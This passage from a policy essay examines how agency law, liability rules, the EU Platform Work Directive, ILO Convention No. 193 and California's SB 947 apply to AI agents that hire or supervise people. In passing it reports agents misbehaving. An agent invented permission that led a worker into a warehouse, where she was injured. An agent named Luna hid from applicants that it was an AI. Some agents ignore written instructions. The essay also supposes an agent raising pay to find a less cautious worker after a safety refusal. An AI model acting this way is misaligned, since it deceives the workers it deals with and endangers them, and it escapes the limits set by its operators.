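Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* points out that agency law developed over centuries to deal with people hiring others who then misbehave. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) defines an agency relationship as one in which a person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, with the power to change their legal position. The property firm's use of its AI agent looks much the same.

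Agency law also covers third parties like Dana. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a third party needs to know that a principal exists to decide whether to deal with them, an issue computer science has neglected. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, questions the common assumption that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability law. The Taskforce similarly found that English law can mostly handle harm from AI without a special regime (SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* summarises its reasoning).

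The main objection is that an AI agent may not have a single principal. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape its behaviour, and that it can't owe loyalty or fear a lawsuit as a human agent can. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent that its developer secretly set up to favour shops that share revenue. The software company in Dana's case could likewise make its agent favour a marketplace that pays commission. Christina Lee, in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, concludes that today's agency law lacks the tools to deal with how companies build and use AI agents.

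These objections matter less for Dana's fee than for her injury. The firm authorised the hiring, so agency law can make the firm pay her, whatever else influenced the agent. Vicarious liability doesn't help with the injury because it doesn't cover AI. Courts could fix much of this problem by treating the agent as the firm's instrument and its messages as the firm's own words. That would help with the false permission, but not with an accident that nobody could have prevented with reasonable care.

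### Ways to assign responsibility

One remedy is to make the company that deploys an agent the formal employer, or employer of record, of anyone the agent hires. Andon Labs has this role at its shop. Dana would then be entitled to a safe system of work no matter who wrote her instructions, and the employer would usually be liable for her trespass. The employer might recover part of the cost from the AI developer if the developer was at fault, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). This arrangement suits a shop with regular staff. For a ten-minute errand, the paperwork could cost more than the job, unless a marketplace acted as the employer for thousands of errands and spread the expense.

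Strict liability would let Dana claim compensation without proving carelessness or becoming an employee. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* argues that it would also stop companies from using an agent's autonomy to avoid liability. Krook suggests the UK's Animals Act as a model, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable if it escapes. But he acknowledges that users might avoid liability if their agent had never behaved dangerously before.

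Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrower rule for companies and users who fail to take reasonable care with generative AI. They would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect full compensation from either. In the example above, if the user had no money, the victim could recover $90,000 or $75,000 from the deployer, depending on the verdict. Dana would still have to prove carelessness, but she would no longer lose compensation because one party couldn't pay.

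Insurance would make either rule more affordable. Suppose one errand in 20,000 causes an injury costing $100,000, or $5 per errand on average. Without liability, Dana bears that expected cost, a fifth of her fee, and probably doesn't know it. If the deployer is liable, it can buy insurance and add the premium to its price. In a 1944 product liability case, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries because they could spread the cost this way.

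Insurers could also charge more for agents that send people into buildings without checking for permission, but they would need claims data first. At the invented injury rate, the 5,500 completed jobs that RentAHuman reported in March would have produced about 0.3 injuries, far too few to set a price.

All these remedies require Dana to find out whom to sue. If a human agent had hired her without naming a principal, she could sue that agent, but she can't sue software. Mehta and Deshkumar support mandatory identification, partly because workers may unknowingly assist in a crime. A label that reads "AI agent" would only partly help Dana, because it doesn't name the firm.

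Even if agents have identification numbers, Krook points out, a user can abandon a penalised agent and start another under a new number. Some researchers therefore propose tying every agent to a human with a unique identity, and grouping each user's agents into a legal entity that can sign contracts and pay fines. A marketplace could start more simply, by verifying who owns each account before an agent can post a job and giving the owner's name to any worker who accepts.

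## What oversight does the law require, and would it reach AI agents?

Oversight rules apply earlier than liability law, which decides who pays after something has gone wrong. They may require a company to explain how its software works, have a person decide on dismissals, or answer a worker who objects. Legislators designed most of these rules for ride-hailing and delivery apps, so their effect on AI agents is uncertain. Two cases help test that effect. One is a marketplace like RentAHuman, where agents post tasks for strangers, and the other is a firm whose agent supervises regular staff, like the Andon Labs shop in San Francisco and café in Stockholm.

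### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone who works through it, the directive presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rules on algorithmic management also cover people who are genuinely self-employed.

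A platform must tell workers in plain language which automated systems it uses, what they monitor, the main factors in their decisions and how much each factor counts. It must also give its grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. Workers must receive this information by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. Uber drivers could then find out whether a high acceptance rate brings better trips, which they now guess at on Reddit. The Directive does not ban pay tailored to each worker, but a platform that used a driver's past behaviour to set her pay would have to disclose that.

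The Directive bans some uses of data outright. A platform's automated systems may not:

- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or about private conversations
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union
- infer traits such as religion, health or migration status
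- identify someone by checking biometric data against a database

A platform would probably break the first of these rules if its AI agent detected that a courier was lonely and emphasized to her how much the team needed her.

At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. The staff who oversee the systems must have the training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not punish staff for doing so. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account "shall be taken by a human being".

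Workers can also ask for an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person. For serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. These rights to explanation and review do not extend to some self-employed people who sell to consumers through online marketplaces, who fall under an earlier EU regulation. A platform that breaks the rules on algorithmic management risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

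Some of these duties fit AI agents poorly. An agent that changes its approach several times a day can't give workers notice of each change, and a language model has no fixed list of factors whose weights a company could publish. To comply, a platform would probably have to make the agent follow criteria set in advance. Workers would understand those criteria better, but could also game them more easily.

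### Few countries met the deadline

The Directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, EUobserver). Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported a day before the deadline that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had the required laws (*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The fourth country appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

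About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Until their country passes a law implementing the Directive, they generally can't rely on it in a lawsuit against a private platform. The European Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), and countries that delay risk fines.

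A month before the Directive's deadline, Germany had no draft bill. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) examines the country's food-delivery sector, where platforms use subcontractors to supply couriers. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, suggests requiring platforms to employ couriers directly. The Directive permits subcontracting but requires governments to give subcontracted couriers the same protection as those who contract directly with the platform. Without such a rule, a platform could leave a small subcontractor to run the AI agent and answer for its decisions.

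### Who counts as a platform?

All of these duties fall on a "digital labour platform", which the European Union defines as a person or company providing a service that meets four conditions:

- It operates at least partly at a distance, for example through a website or app.
- It responds to a request from the recipient of the service.
- It organises work that individuals do for payment, and this is a "necessary and essential component" of the service.
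- It uses automated systems to monitor workers, or to make or support decisions that significantly affect them.

Uber meets all four. RentAHuman operates online and responds to customers' requests, but whether it organises the work is debatable, because customers or their agents set the price and choose the worker, while the site mainly handles the payment. RentAHuman would also have to use automated systems of the kind the law covers. Software that ranked workers in search results would probably qualify, because the ranking would affect who gets work.

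Even if the site is a platform under the Directive, the customer who sent the agent is not, so the Directive does not require the customer to explain the agent's decisions. If the agent rejects a worker's photographs and the site withholds her pay, she could ask the site for its reasons, but the site may be able to tell her only that the agent rejected them.

The Stockholm café falls outside the definition because it sells coffee and sandwiches, not work that it organises at a customer's request. It would fall outside however closely its agent, Mona, monitored the baristas. But a company that sold the public an AI assistant, and let it send people out on customers' errands, would meet all four conditions. Whether the Directive applies therefore depends on the kind of business using the agent, not on how much control the agent has over workers.

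Other EU laws partly fill the gap for ordinary firms. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* explains that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all employers, but its article on automated decisions applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a manager approves Mona's recommendation after hardly looking at it, the decision may still fall outside that article. The EU's AI Act classifies several uses of AI in employment as high-risk and creates a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it doesn't give every worker the full sequence of explanation, challenge and review.

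### ILO Convention No. 193

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions jointly set labour standards. Its annual conference adopted the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193, on 12 June 2026. This is the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026).

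The Convention requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems before they start work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of decisions that significantly harm their access to work, and for a review if the platform withholds pay or closes their account. The review must have "appropriate human involvement", which is vaguer than the Directive, which sets a two-week limit and requires a person to decide on suspensions.

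The Convention's safety protections cover more people than the Directive's safety duties, which protect only those in an employment relationship. Under the Convention, any platform worker may leave a situation they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger, without "undue consequences". In the earlier example, Dana could have refused to enter the warehouse even as a self-employed worker, if the marketplace counted as a platform.

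The Convention would probably cover RentAHuman. It applies to any person or company that uses automated decision-making systems and "organizes and/or facilitates work performed by persons for remuneration or payment" at someone's request. "Facilitates" is broader than the Directive's wording. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that the negotiating record supports excluding noticeboards and job boards that don't structure payment, matching or ratings. RentAHuman is more than a noticeboard because it holds customers' money and lets agents search for workers by location and rate. The Stockholm café is not a platform under either the Convention or the Directive.

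The Convention does not yet bind any country. It applies only to countries that ratify it, and comes into force 12 months after two have done so. Even if two countries ratified it today, it would not bind them until December 2027. Unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their government to ratify in September, according to *Mauritius*, a report by the global union federation BWI.

Delegates approved the convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions by De Stefano's count and 38 in Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*. Employers' and workers' delegates vote as well as governments. The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against, while 14 abstained, including those of the UK, India and Japan, according to Bot Populi. Several countries with large gig economies may therefore not ratify it.

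Countries that do ratify will have a lot of discretion. They can exclude limited categories of platforms if they face serious practical problems, and the ILO ran out of time to finish a Recommendation with more detailed guidance, as RIPESS (2026), a network of social-economy organisations, points out. A government could use that discretion to include marketplaces for AI agents or leave them out.

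### California's "No Robo Bosses" laws

California has the strongest rules in the United States, although its first attempt failed. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, the original "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. According to the law firm Ogletree, the bill would also have required employers to give staff and job applicants written notice that they used AI in employment decisions. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Newsom shared the bill author's concerns but thought the rules too broad.

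Newsom signed a narrower version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed seven of the nine AI bills unions wanted, after they warned that their support for any presidential campaign would depend on such laws. The seven also include AB 1883, which restricts software that infers workers' emotions, and SB 951, which requires employers to give AI-related information when automation leads to mass layoffs. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

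From 1 July 2027, SB 947 will ban employers from disciplining or dismissing people based solely on an automated system. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that if an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result using the data behind it or other relevant information. The employer must then tell the employee that it relied on the software, name someone to contact, and describe the employee's own data on request.

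SB 947 covers a firm whose agent supervises staff. Had it applied to the dismissal at Andon Market, the lab would have had to verify the employee's late arrivals and explain in writing the role of its agent, Luna. The lab had already reviewed Luna's recommendation, so the written notice would have been the main new requirement. These duties don't extend to hiring, so SB 947 would not have required Luna to tell applicants that it was an AI, though the vetoed bill would have required a notice to applicants that AI was involved.

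SB 947 is less likely to help someone who takes a single errand from a marketplace. A California Assembly committee analysis of a mid-2026 version counted independent contractors as workers, but CDF Labor Law describes duties that employers owe to employees. Even if the law covers contractors, an agent never hiring someone again may not count as discipline or dismissal.

No other state bans sole reliance on software for these decisions, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Some have weaker rules. Illinois, for example, requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and prohibits discriminatory uses. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called American workplaces "the wild west" in an interview for *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant,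 2026).

Assuming that each law were in force where the work took place, coverage would look roughly like this:

| Who uses or hosts the agent | Platform Work Directive | Convention No. 193 | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace where agents post tasks | Arguable | Probably covered | Doubtful |
| Customer whose agent hires through it | Not covered | Not covered | Doubtful for a single errand |
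| Company whose agent sends people on other customers' errands | Covered | Covered | Depends on the workers' status |
| Firm whose agent supervises its own staff | Not covered | Not covered | Covered for discipline and dismissal |

### Does human review work?

The value of these laws depends heavily on what the human reviewer does. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this in April 2023, in cases that British and Portuguese drivers brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had deactivated several drivers for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed their cases. A lower court had accepted this argument, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". It treated the deactivations as automated decisions under the GDPR, which entitled the drivers to an explanation.

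The Ola ruling was more about access to information on automated scoring than about dismissal. The court ruled that Ola had to explain how it used scores such as a driver's estimated probability of fraud. In both companies' cases, it rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding the information drivers needed.

The Directive avoids part of this dispute because its rights to explanation and review also cover decisions that software only "supported", so a platform can't escape them by having a person click "approve". But the person who must make the final decision on a suspension might still approve whatever the software recommends.

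People often defer to software. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it were more likely to miss the event than students working alone. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though their instruments contradicted it. In the Minecraft experiment described earlier, human managers who saw an AI's advice gave the top rating less often, but they still paid far more than the AI did alone, so their review was more than symbolic.

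Good reviewers also need information that the software lacks. SmarterArticles' blog post *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) criticizes SB 947 for letting a reviewer check the software's output against the software's own numbers. The post cites a 2018 letter in which Amazon's lawyer wrote that a warehouse system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without supervisors' input. Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said supervisors could override the system.

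Suppose software recommends dismissing 1,000 workers and is wrong about 100 of them. In 30 of those cases, the mistake is visible in the data, such as a late arrival counted twice. In the other 70, the data are accurate but leave out the reason for the worker's record, such as a broken scanner. A perfectly careful reviewer who sees only the data can save the first 30 jobs. Talking to all 1,000 workers for 20 minutes each could save the other 70. At $30 an hour, those conversations would cost $10,000, or about $143 per additional wrongful dismissal prevented.

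De Stefano argues that a review under the Convention must be of this fuller kind, in which a person listens to the worker's explanation, examines the facts and can reverse the decision. SB 947 permits the fuller review but doesn't require it. Its penalties may also be too low to ensure even a basic check. If checking a case costs $10, and one violation in 100 leads to the $500 civil penalty, an employer that skips the check saves $10 and pays an average of $5 in penalties. The state's Labor Commissioner can also seek reinstatement, which would cost the employer more.

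Regulators could require platforms to mix some cases with known errors into reviewers' work and publish how many the reviewers catch. This would test reviewers better than the rate at which they overturn decisions, which could be low even for careful reviewers if the software is accurate.

### What an AI agent would need

Even effective review of dismissals would have done little for Dana, who got hurt because an agent invented permission to enter a warehouse. Preventing that kind of harm requires rules about what an agent does before and during a job.

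Limits on what the agent may promise would have helped the most. An agent could offer pay within its budget and set a deadline on its own, but need a person's approval before telling a worker that a site is safe, that the owner has agreed or that more work will follow. Ordinary software should enforce these limits by holding such messages for approval, since some agents ignore written instructions. Workers would sometimes have to wait for an answer, and the software would miss some promises and hold up some harmless messages.

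Dana also needed a person she could reach before she climbed through the fence. The Directive already requires platforms to provide a contact person with the authority to discuss a decision, but only after the platform has made it. Suppose a company's agent runs 2,000 jobs a month, and one in 100 leads to a 15-minute call. The calls would take five hours a month, which at $30 an hour would add 7.5 cents to the cost of each job. Keeping someone on call all night would cost much more, so the company might let its agent send people out only when a staff member is on duty.

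A right to refuse dangerous work means less to someone hired for one errand than to an employee, because she loses the fee and what she spent getting there. A marketplace could pay her a fixed sum for the wasted trip. If the sum is $10 and one job in 50 ends this way, the average cost per job rises by 20 cents. Some workers would invent dangers to collect the money, so the marketplace might ask for a photograph or limit the number of claims.

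The marketplace should also pause a listing after a safety report until a person has checked it. Otherwise an agent might treat a worker's refusal as a sign that the pay was too low, raise its offer and find someone less cautious. Workers need to be able to report problems to the marketplace, because a report to the agent might go no further.

Workers should know that an AI is hiring them, and for whom. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. A label on a marketplace listing would let workers know before they apply. Luna left out that it was an AI because good candidates might lose interest. Losing them would hurt the employer, but that risk also means the information matters to applicants.

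Finally, the operator should keep an automatic log of the goal it gave the agent, every instruction to a worker, and each decision about pay or proof. The Directive lets courts order platforms to disclose evidence, but that only helps if the platform has kept records. If workers received copies of their own messages, they could check their pay more easily than Uber drivers, who had to make data-access requests. The log would also contain addresses, photographs and complaints, so the operator should restrict access to it and delete it once the time limit for legal claims has passed.

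### Who should carry the cost?

Someone who pays $25 for an errand can't build a logging system or staff a phone line. Marketplaces and companies that supply agents could provide both for many users, and marketplaces can refuse agents that don't comply. This would favour large sites over small ones and might raise prices enough that some small jobs disappear. Newcomers who need those jobs to get a first review would lose the most.

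Stricter rules could also push hiring elsewhere. If only sites that structure the work count as platforms, a marketplace could try to avoid the rules by dropping escrow and ratings and becoming a noticeboard. Workers would then lose the protection of escrow. Applying the duties to anyone who uses an agent to hire or direct people would remove this incentive, but regulators would find it harder to inspect thousands of users than a few sites.

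Employers might object that a human supervisor doesn't have to record every instruction or ask permission before making a promise. Wolters Kluwer's article argues that protection should depend on how much an automated system affects someone's livelihood, whether or not a platform is involved. Citing the labour-law scholar David Cabrelli, it also cautions that ordinary workplaces may not need every safeguard written for platforms. A shop whose owner is there every day needs a contact person less than a company whose AI agent sends strangers into empty buildings. Nobody has yet tested how well these measures work for agents that hire people, so regulators could begin with physically dangerous jobs, where a mistake would harm workers most.
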